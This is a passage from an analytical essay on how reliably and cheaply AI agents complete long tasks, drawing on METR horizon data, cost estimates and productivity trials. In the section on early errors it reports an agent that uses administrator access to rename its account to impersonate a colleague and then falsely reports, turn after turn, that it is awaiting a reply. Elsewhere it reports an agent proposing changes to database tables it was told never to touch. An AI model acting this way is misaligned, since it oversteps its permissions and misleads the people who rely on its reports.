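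One of METR's results did not fit the constant-hazard model, as Ord pointed out. People in METR's data succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still succeeded more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord's paper gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his squaring rule puts it at about 0.4%, so the misfit is much worse than he suggested.

### A hazard that falls with length

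In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard for AI agents as well. A new analysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton had convinced him. Hamilton used a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

$$p(t)=\left(\tfrac12\right)^{(t/h)^k}$$

With $k=1$ this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rises during the task if $k$ is above 1, like the risk of breakdown in an ageing machine, and falls if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For people he estimated about 0.37, which gives a success rate of 22% at 12 hours, matching the result that Ord's model did not fit.

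A lower $k$ makes an agent better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon but worse on shorter ones. The table compares three curves with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Task length | Constant hazard ($k=1$) | Typical model ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

The curves differ most at very high success rates. Setting $p(t)=0.99$ and solving for $t$ gives the 99% horizon:

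$$t_{99}=h\left(\frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5}\right)^{1/k}\approx h\times 0.0145^{1/k}$$

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and its risk of failure is constant over time, it can complete tasks of about 14 minutes with 99% reliability. If the risk instead falls as the task goes on, following a Weibull distribution with $k=0.6$, the 99% horizon is only about 50 seconds. An agent with a 14-minute horizon could do useful office work, but at 50 seconds it would need someone watching it.

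Ord warns that the data can't settle values such as the 99% horizon. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord leans towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the fit. He puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's. For a 16-hour horizon, though, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of four to ten minutes, which is only five to twelve times the Weibull's. Telling the curves apart would take a great many runs on very short tasks.

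The human curve gives another reason for caution. With $k=0.37$ and a 16-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is about 0.6 seconds. A professional who completes half of 16-hour tasks surely doesn't fail more than 1% of one-second tasks, so the Weibull curve presumably stops fitting people well before tasks get that short, and it may stop fitting models too.

### What better models have changed

Hamilton's other finding is more relevant to whether intelligence is the limit. As models improved over the years, $k$ barely changed. Instead, the second number in the Weibull curve changed, which lowered the hazard by the same factor at every length. If this continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon but stay about 1,200 times shorter. It would need about ten doublings to reach today's 50% horizon, which would take nearly six years if it doubles every seven months, or about three and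 a half years if it doubles every four.

By this account, more capable models become more reliable on any given task, so the gap between what models can do and what firms can rely on will not simply keep widening. But a firm that needs 99% reliability gets it years after models are reported to reach 50%, and that wait will shorten only if developers find a way to raise reliability faster than general progress does.

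Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like $k$, because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled when the estimate was close to that of other models, and thinks the data for any single model may be too noisy to explain.

The falling hazard can be consistent with the running-total experiment, where models made more mistakes as they went on, because METR's success rates come from comparing short tasks with long ones and don't show when in a task an agent went wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard within each task, with a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its failure rate over the whole set still falls. It fails 27% of the tasks in the first hour, 20% of the remaining ones in the second hour and 10% of those still left in the fourth, because most of the tasks it hasn't failed by then are easy ones.

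Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. It means that a $k$ of 0.6 doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they continue a task. METR's human data pools people of different ability, which lowers $k$ in the same way, so the lower human value doesn't prove that people are better at recovering from mistakes, though Ord thinks they may be.

All these curves also depend on human time being a good guide to difficulty, which it isn't in some fields. When METR compared time horizons across domains, it left benchmarks out of the main analysis if the link between human time and success was too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

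### Experiments on lengthened tasks

Experimenters can avoid the problem of mixed tasks by taking one kind of task and making it longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either added steps that the agent couldn't skip or joined several small tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs, and their main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

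Success rates held steady or fell slowly at first as tasks got longer, then dropped abruptly to near zero. The drop came after very few extra subtasks in website and robot tasks, and after more in operating system and database tasks. If every step had the same probability $p$ of success, the success rate over $n$ steps would be $p^n$, which falls fastest at the start and then levels off. The abrupt drop suggests instead that each added step was more likely to fail as tasks got longer.

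A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Bad plans for part of the task, forgotten instructions and limited memory made up a substantial share of them. In one of the group's examples, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments tables of a database. During a later clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, even though the instruction is still in its context.

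The group concludes that larger models alone are unlikely to solve this, but it tested only two models, one of them a small version of GPT-5, which is too few to show what happens as models grow. The labels are also uncertain, despite the number of runs. The group checked them on 40 failures, where two human experts agreed only moderately well (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

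*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found an even faster collapse in nine mostly old or small models, such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with two links. With 16 links, none succeeded more than a third of the time.

The strongest models in Mittal's test also got worse faster than they would have with a constant error rate per step. Qwen2.5-72B followed eight links 87% of the time. With a constant error rate, its success rate for 16 links would be the square of that, or 75%, but it was 13%. DeepSeek-V3 would have succeeded about 45% of the time at 16 links, but its actual rate was 27%. Each measured rate seems to come from only about 15 runs. Across all of Mittal's long runs, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third to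 44% in the last, which fits the same pattern.

Mittal's forecasts for real work are much less reliable than these measurements. The paper applies the formula $p^n$ to an average step success rate of 61% and reports a 42% chance of completing eight steps, but the formula gives 2%.

### Whether length itself is the problem

The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours, for 23,392 runs in total. Agents received partial credit for each part of a task they completed. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 for the shortest to 0.44 for the longest, but on document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

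A likely explanation is that the two kinds of work grow longer in different ways. Khanal and colleagues note that the time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to the number of actions an agent needs. Reading five long documents takes a person hours, but an agent can load them all at once. Adding a login system to a program requires a series of changes that depend on one another, whoever does it. If dependent steps are the main reason agents fail, a two-hour reading job may be safer to give an agent than a half-hour programming job.

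The same study found that the strongest of its open models "melted down" most often, in up to 19% of runs. The researchers attribute this to more ambitious strategies. They detect a meltdown when the agent's choice of tools suddenly becomes more disorderly over five calls. This method may count some legitimate exploration as a meltdown, and it would miss an agent that calls the same tool over and over, because repetition doesn't increase disorder.

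Khanal and colleagues gave ten models a scaffold that stores notes about earlier events. None did better with it on long tasks, and some did worse. Mittal instead shortened the history that models could see while carrying the current state forward, and their success fell faster as tasks got longer. Sinha and colleagues had found that removing old turns helped, but their task needed only the latest total from those turns. An agent in the middle of a real project may still need its reasons for an earlier decision. So there is probably no single right amount of history to keep, and the agent or its scaffold has to select what still matters.

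### Early errors and ignored evidence

In long tasks, the error that causes a failure often happens well before anyone could notice it from the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. The median position of that error was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the bad result was two thirds of the run.

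In a simulated software company, one agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Then it sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The agents lacked either the habit or the ability to check their beliefs against what they saw, more than they lacked information.

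The study has important limits. A language model, Claude, did the tracing, and it rated its confidence as high in only 38 of the records. The runs came from existing public collections, so they may not represent the newest agents. The study also includes only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice an early mistake and go on to succeed.

Some of the failures weren't caused by the model's mistakes. In the larger collection, 26 of one system's 58 runs ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A more intelligent model would not have prevented this unless it avoided setting off the filter.

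### Catching mistakes before they spread

The formula $p^n$ assumes that no mistake can be repaired. If an agent finds and repairs a share $c$ of its mistakes, the step error rate that matters is

$$(1-p)(1-c)$$

An agent that repairs nine out of ten mistakes can therefore do jobs ten times as long, just as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, attributes the growth in time horizons partly to this sort of improvement, citing "greater reliability and self-awareness in task execution" alongside better reasoning and tool use.

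A firm can also check the agent's work, and checking each step can take far less work than checking only the finished job. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and the agent gets 99% of them right. If the firm tests only the finished job and starts again after every failure, it needs about 23,000 attempts on average to get a correct result. If a test after each step catches every mistake, the agent finishes the job after redoing about ten steps. If that test misses one mistake in ten, the chance of a correct result is 37%.

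Programming has many such tests, and a program can also check much of a travel plan. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, traces results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of multi-day trips with many requirements. GPT-4 satisfied all the requirements in 0.6% of its plans. Stronger reasoning models raised this to about 10%, and adding programs that formally check the requirements raised it to about 65%. The checks therefore added far more than the better models did on this benchmark. But a formal checker needs requirements such as a budget or a date, so it can't tell whether the travellers will enjoy the trip.

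Without an outside check, the agent has to judge its own attempts. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which neither reasoning for longer nor choosing among several attempts reliably improved results. According to the study, choosing among attempts fell short because of a "verification gap", meaning that the agents often couldn't tell which attempt had solved the task. A better model might close this gap, so more intelligence could help even when one of the agent's attempts is already right.

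Starting again from a saved point has limits too. In the study of 95 failed runs, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Some actions also have effects that a restart can't undo. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a restored agent can repeat a payment it has already made. They think a separate judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored would address most of the failures, but they did not build and test one.

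### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates error correction with a weak model. The task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has $2^{20}-1$ moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, strong models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

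Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length, and split the work as finely as possible, with one call to the model per move. Each call receives the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Nothing else carries over to the next call, so earlier confusion can't spread through a growing conversation.

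The system then takes a vote on every move. It keeps asking the model until one answer has three more votes than any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins by a lead of $d$ votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

Without voting, a model that makes one mistake in 1,000 moves has effectively no chance of a perfect solution. Requiring a lead of three votes for each move cuts its error rate to about one in a billion moves and raises its chance of solving the whole puzzle to 99.9%. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong would have a 98% chance with a lead of eight. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer jobs need only a few more votes per move.

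These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If the model regularly made the same mistake at some position, its votes there would tend to agree on the wrong move. The system therefore discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from confused reasoning. In two trial runs on 10,000 random moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, the system solved the puzzle without an error, though one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

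Voting works much less well on whole tasks. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the majority answer from several runs barely increased the number of words a model could add up. Meyerson and colleagues' analysis suggests a likely reason, which is that a call covering more steps is less likely to get all of them right, so correct answers become too rare to win a vote. They calculate that the cost of a reliable result rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

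The million-step result is good evidence that a long task doesn't always need a more intelligent model. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary long work, because the researchers supplied what such work usually lacks. They gave the model the strategy. Each step had exactly one correct answer, short enough to compare word for word, and the position of the disks contained everything the next step needed. (A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge.)

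Parts of the invoice job resemble this. An agent could convert thousands of invoices one at a time, with several votes on each and a check that the totals add up. But voting can fail when the agent has to decide what the export should contain. If the customer's request is ambiguous and the model misreads it the same way 60% of the time, the right reading will be the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead reduces that to 2%. A better model could help by reading the request correctly more than half the time, because voting would then favour the right reading.

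Someone also has to divide the job into steps. In debugging, nobody can list the steps in advance, because one repair can reveal the next problem. Meyerson and colleagues separate *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (finding one), and their main experiment tests only execution. They have begun to let agents propose ways of splitting a problem and vote on the proposals. Early results on multiplying large numbers are promising, but multiplication has one right answer at every stage. The researchers leave open whether people or models can find such a division for most important problems. Finding one may take considerable intelligence.

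## What long autonomous work costs

Retries, votes and checks can all make an agent more reliable, but each adds to the cost. If the newest models cost more than a day's wages to do a day's work, METR's time horizons will be longer than the tasks firms want to pay models to do.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord suggested that costs had plausibly grown exponentially, since over seven years models had grown about 4,000 times larger and were producing about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He proposed tracking an agent's *hourly cost*, which is the cost of running the agent on a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $10, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

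If horizons and running costs both triple every year, the hourly cost stays the same, but if running costs grow faster, the best agents become less competitive with people as they improve. Ord compared this to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do at a price hardly anyone would pay.

### Sweet spots and saturation points

METR's total spending can be many times what a result required, because METR runs each model until performance stops improving, and sometimes far longer. Ord therefore worked from a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the money spent per task, both on logarithmic scales. The line for human engineers is almost straight, since eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one, while the agents' curves all flatten out as spending rises.

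Let $h(C)$ be the horizon an agent reaches when it spends $C$ per task. Its hourly cost is $C/h(C)$, which is lowest where

$$\frac{d\ln h}{d\ln C}=1$$

At this point, which Ord calls the *sweet spot*, spending 1% more extends the horizon by 1%. Below it, the horizon grows proportionally faster than spending, so the average cost per hour falls. Above it, the average cost rises. (Ord also says diminishing marginal returns set in here, but they set in a little earlier.) His *saturation point* is where the slope drops to a tenth, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary. There, spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%.

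A human engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they cost least per hour, the agents ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3. They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4 reached $13 an hour at the start of its plateau, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. That is about $10 for the shorter task and $240 for the longer one, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

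On the chart, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He concluded that practical use would lag increasingly behind METR's trend.

### How far to trust the 2025 figures

Ord himself doubted the prices for OpenAI's models. METR had apparently estimated them from the price of o1, an older model, and he thought the true costs could be several times lower. Much of his case depends on these models, since the highest figure he quotes for any agent not from OpenAI is $13 an hour, for Grok 4. If the price used for o3 were three times too high, its cost would fall from $350 an hour to about the human wage. In a second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, longer horizons also went with more computation, but the gap between OpenAI's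 models and the rest was smaller.

Ord's method may overstate the hourly cost even where the prices are right. The chart appears to show the spending limit for each task, and an agent that finishes early spends less. METR also fits the 50% horizon to tasks of every length, so a few successes on very long tasks can extend it. Suppose an agent needs a $40 limit to complete some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise its horizon to two hours. Ord's method would divide $40 by two hours and get $20 an hour. If the agent finishes ordinary two-hour tasks for $5, those tasks actually cost $2.50 an hour.

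The shape of his curves has held up better than the dollar figures. In a July note on measuring ability, METR (2026) still shows returns to spending flattening sooner for agents than for people. It considers this accurate for most tasks today, though that could change.

Newer models don't follow a single cost trend. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares models on a common set of tests, found that GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it used fewer tokens, because each token cost more. Astra also matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with about a third of the output, 27,000 tokens per task against 78,000. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, two other cost comparisons contradicted each other because a task's cost depends so much on the prompt, the effort setting, the scaffold and how much of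 the input the provider has already stored.

### What makes up an agent's bill

An agent normally sends the model the whole record of its work at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends about 10 million tokens, and one of 200 steps about 40 million. Providers keep a cached copy of the repeated part and charge much less for it, and many scaffolds shorten the record once it gets long. Without caching or shortening, an agent that takes twice as many steps costs up to four times as much.

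*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of using agents to fix bugs in open-source software, at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

A cheaper run can cost more per success if it fails more often. On one of the five bugs in the study, agents given the original bug report succeeded 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. If a low-effort run costs $1 and a high-effort run $1.80, each success costs $2.13 at low effort and $1.82 at high effort, not counting the time spent finding out which attempts failed. Agents given more structured descriptions of the same bug succeeded 99.6% of the time on average, so a clearer request could help as much as more thinking. Agents almost always fixed three of the other four bugs at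 any setting, which left little room for improvement.

### Larger tasks and larger shares of the wage

An agent's rising cost is harmless if the agent is simply doing more work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that an agent's cost matters relative to the cost of a person doing the same task.

If a person earns $120 an hour, an agent that spends $3 on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task costs 2.5% of the human wage both times. Its successor could do 80-hour tasks for $240 each and still cost 2.5%. But if a new model succeeds on the one-hour task only because it spends $60 instead of $3, it costs half the wage and has lost much of its price advantage over human labour. Another twentyfold increase would raise the cost to $1,200, ten times the wage.

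Ord's hourly cost already accounts for the size of the task, so he and Greenblatt are measuring the same thing. They disagree about whether AI's hourly cost has risen as a share of the human wage. It has risen in Ord's figures, but the problems with prices and spending limits affect the very numbers that result depends on.

Fixed benchmarks avoid part of this difficulty, because the questions stay the same size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines archived prices with the number of tokens that models used on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), AIME (competition maths problems) and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software). The cost of running the best model on these benchmarks grew by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The time a person would need for the same questions didn't change, so the best models became more expensive relative to the cost of that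 person's time.

On GPQA-Diamond, this spending paid for a large part of the progress, since scores improved about half as fast with the cost held fixed. On the other two benchmarks, the best models improved only 12–14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend, so most of their progress would have happened without higher spending. Rising spending therefore can't be the general explanation for better models, and it explains least on the benchmark closest to an agent's work.

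### The same ability gets cheaper

A firm doesn't have to buy the best model. Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best when they came out, so it doesn't show how the price of an ability changes after it first appears. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5–10 each year.

One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to get 27% of them right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Companies cut these costs by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on better chips.

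A job that an AI can first do for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later if the price falls tenfold a year, or $2,000 if it falls fivefold. Epoch AI warns that the fall could slow, because a model may need some minimum size to work well as an agent. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to be brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of dependable work may have fallen less than benchmarks suggest.

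Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5–10 a year. They attribute about a threefold fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Their evidence is weakest for agents. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a 4.7-fold fall, is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a price rise of nearly half.

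Epoch AI has since raised its estimate, and said in September 2026 that the price of AI falls by a factor of 13 each year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, effort settings and token budgets, so it applies to a buyer who switches whenever something cheaper appears.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measures something closer to an official price index and finds a much slower fall in prices. Statistical agencies often follow the price of the same product from month to month, but AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. An index that follows existing models therefore fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's main index, which uses a statistical model to hold capability constant, fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

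A 40% fall divides the price by 1.7 each year, far less than 5 or 10. The results differ partly because Zhu measures the price per token across all models on sale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues concentrate on the best value at each score and also count the tokens needed. The starting dates differ too. But in Zhu's data, even the price of the cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability fell by only about 37% a year, so including poor-value models doesn't fully explain the gap.

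The 40% estimate is also sensitive to which benchmarks and months are included. When Zhu removed six benchmarks that may have been in the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated rate of decline dropped to about 29%, with an interval that includes no decline. Two months in 2025 account for half the decline, and prices at constant capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

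Zhu's clearest warning is about the price of a completed task, which is what matters for long autonomous work. The study has token counts from only one measurement, in July or August 2026, and applies them to every earlier month, so it can't show whether models now need fewer tokens for the same job. All the intervals in this series include zero, so the price per task may have risen or fallen. Zhu has withdrawn the result for completed tasks that appeared in the paper's first version.

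### Why both trends can hold

The price of a given level of AI ability can fall while the price of the best work rises. Suppose, as Gundlach and colleagues do, that running a model becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better result takes 100 times as much computation. The old result then costs a tenth of what it did before, while the better result costs 10 times the old result's original price.

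Ord gives a reason to expect this to continue. He argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, helps largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for a long output every time it generates one. Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for its o1 model that matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take 10,000 times more of this training. Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs explain much of the gain from reinforcement learning, but doubts the 10,000 figure because it comes from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis, and because training methods have probably become more efficient since.

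If Ord is right about the cost of new abilities, there will be a delay before they are as cheap as human labour. If o3's cost of $350 an hour is accurate and falls fivefold each year, the same work would reach the human wage of $120 in about eight months. With a tenfold annual fall, it would take less than six. At Zhu's rate it would take just over two years, though that rate leaves out any saving in the number of tokens. A fixed delay of this kind would slow deployment without preventing it. The lag would grow, as Ord predicts, only if each new horizon arrived at a higher multiple of the wage than the one before.

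A shortage of chips may limit how far the price of long autonomous work can fall for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power, and notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. While it does, AI companies have little reason to pass on all of their savings to customers.

### The cost of an accepted result

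An hourly cost leaves out two things a firm has to pay for, which are the attempts that fail and the work of finding out which ones did. Let $R$ be the cost of one run, $K$ the cost of checking its result, and $p$ the chance that the run succeeds. If the firm keeps trying until a result passes, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average and pays for a run and a check each time. The average cost of an accepted result is

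$$\frac{R+K}{p}$$

In a hypothetical example, an engineer would do a task in eight hours for $960. An agent attempts it for $40, or $5 for each hour the engineer would take, and succeeds half the time. If an engineer needs one hour to check the work, each attempt costs $160 and each accepted result $320, a third of the engineer's price. If checking takes four hours, each attempt costs $520 and each accepted result $1,040. The agent is then more expensive than the engineer, although running it still costs only 4% of the engineer's wage.

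The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, but an earlier failure can lower that chance a lot. METR's GPT-5 agent always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and had mixed results on another third. If each attempt at a mixed task is a coin flip, then after one failure on a task near the horizon, a second attempt has only about a one in six chance of success.

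With a one-hour check, that second attempt costs $160 for a one-in-six chance of saving $960, so the firm can expect to break even. It might as well hand the task to an engineer after the first failure. The average cost is then $160 for the attempt plus half of $960, or $640. The agent still saves a third of the engineer's cost, but only half as much as the formula predicted.

The first attempt is worthwhile only if its success rate is above a threshold, as with a developer deciding whether to use an agent at all. Here the threshold is the cost of the attempt divided by the cost of having a person do the task, which is 17% if the check takes one hour and 54% if it takes four.

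Real success rates on freelance work have only recently come close to the lower threshold. The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 15.8% of them, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. If these projects had the costs in the example, Fable 5 would fall just short of the lower threshold, and Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, would reach half of it. A firm could still benefit by giving the agent only the kinds of project it usually gets right.

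The comparison slightly favors the engineer because it leaves out that people make mistakes too and that many firms check an engineer's work before using it. If the engineer succeeds 90% of the time and the work needs the same one-hour check, an accepted result from the engineer costs $1,200 instead of $960.

### What each improvement is worth

The table changes one input of the example at a time and leaves the others alone. It uses the simple formula, with independent attempts.

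| | Checking takes 1 hour | Checking takes 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $320 | $1,040 |
| Tokens cost a tenth as much | $248 | $968 |
| Running the agent is free | $240 | $960 |
| Checking takes half as long | $200 | $560 |
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time | $178 | $578 |
| The agent always succeeds, but the firm still checks | $160 | $520 |

When checking takes four hours, the agent would only match the engineer's cost even if computing were free. Halving the checking time helps slightly more than raising the success rate from 50% to 90%. When checking takes one hour, raising the success rate helps slightly more. By the marginal test, more capability is worth a lot in both cases, as long as it raises the success rate on this task. Cheaper tokens are worth much less because they affect only the smallest part of the cost.

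That changes when the run is expensive. An eight-hour task at $50 an hour costs $400 to attempt, and with a one-hour check, an accepted result costs $1,040. A tenfold fall in token prices would cut this to $320. So Ord's worry applies to agents whose running cost is close to a human wage, and a year or two of falling prices can make checking the main cost instead.

Success rates fall as tasks get longer, which raises the cost of each accepted result. Suppose the task takes sixteen hours, the run and the check each cost twice as much, and the success rate drops to 25%. With a two-hour check, an accepted result costs $1,280, or two thirds of the engineer's price, compared with one third for the eight-hour task. If the firm can split the job into two eight-hour parts and check the first before the agent starts the second, the total falls to $640. Checking both parts takes as long as checking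 the whole job once, but the firm no longer has to discard a good first half when the second half fails. This works only if someone can judge the first half on its own, which is often hard with a design or an investigation.

The median OpenAI researcher's usage would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, enough to pay for 20 hours of Ord's human engineer. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, and its researchers are well placed to check the output. A firm with neither advantage would need the agents to replace or add about two and a half working days of engineering every day to justify the same bill.

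### When a failure gets through

Checks also miss things. Let $d$ be the share of failed attempts that the check catches, and $L$ the loss from each failure that gets through, including the cost of doing the task again. Over many tasks, the cost for each result that is really correct is

$$\frac{R+K+(1-p)(1-d)L}{p}$$

In the example with a one-hour check, a reviewer who catches 90% of failures lets through one bad result for every ten good ones. If each bad result costs the firm $5,000, the cost of a correct result rises from $320 to $820. If each costs $6,400, the agent no longer saves any money. A tax column missing from a draft might cost nothing, while one missing from invoices already sent to customers could easily cost more than $6,400.

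A better model also produces fewer failures for the reviewer to miss. With a 90% success rate and the same reviewer, a correct result costs $233, including losses from missed failures. But the remaining failures may be harder to spot, as Karpathy found when obvious coding errors gave way to subtle conceptual ones. If the reviewer now catches only half of them, a correct result costs $456, which is still well below $820, so the better model is worth having. Losses from missed failures then fall by $222 per correct result, half as much as if the reviewer still caught 90%.

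When failures are rare, a firm has to decide whether to check at all. The consultancy Signal65 reports that Claude Fable 5.1, the best model it has measured, does 98.6% of single jobs correctly, at a cost of $2.46 per correct job. Ten thousand jobs would cost about $24,000 and include about 140 failures. Having someone spend three minutes checking each job, at $120 an hour, would cost another $60,000, or about $430 per failure even if the checks caught every one. The firm should check everything if a missed failure costs more than that on average, and otherwise check only the riskiest jobs or a sample. To choose the riskiest jobs, it needs an agent whose confidence is lower when it is wrong.

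These calculations don't help with work that is still too difficult for AI agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. If an agent never does a task well enough, the cost per accepted result is infinite, whatever the tokens and checking cost.

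## What changed at work as models improved

Models improved so much between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026 that the period serves as a rough version of the marginal test. METR's 50% horizon rose from about 3 hours for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in less than a year. If capability was the binding constraint, finished work should also have increased sharply soon after each new model. If something else was the constraint, people should have produced many more drafts but not much more finished work.

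The test is rough because scaffolds also improved, firms spent more on tokens, and people had time to practise. The first people to adopt agents were probably those who expected to gain most. Software offers the best evidence because nearly every step of the work leaves a dated record.

### Experienced developers, with and without AI

The first careful measurement found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects, on which they had worked for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI, which mostly meant a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.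 The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%.

At the time, models could already do about half of the hour-long software tasks in METR's tests. But METR measured a task's length by how long it took people who were new to the project. People who know a project well can do the same tasks faster themselves, so an agent has to succeed more often before it saves them time.

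METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% (confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase). For the 47 new recruits, it estimates a 4% cut (confidence interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). At face value, a task that took an hour without AI took 71 minutes with it in the first trial, and 49 minutes for the returning developers in the second.

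This is weak evidence that better models change how people work. Both intervals include zero effect. The returning developers had also had more practice, and many open-source developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code, so the model was not the only thing that changed.

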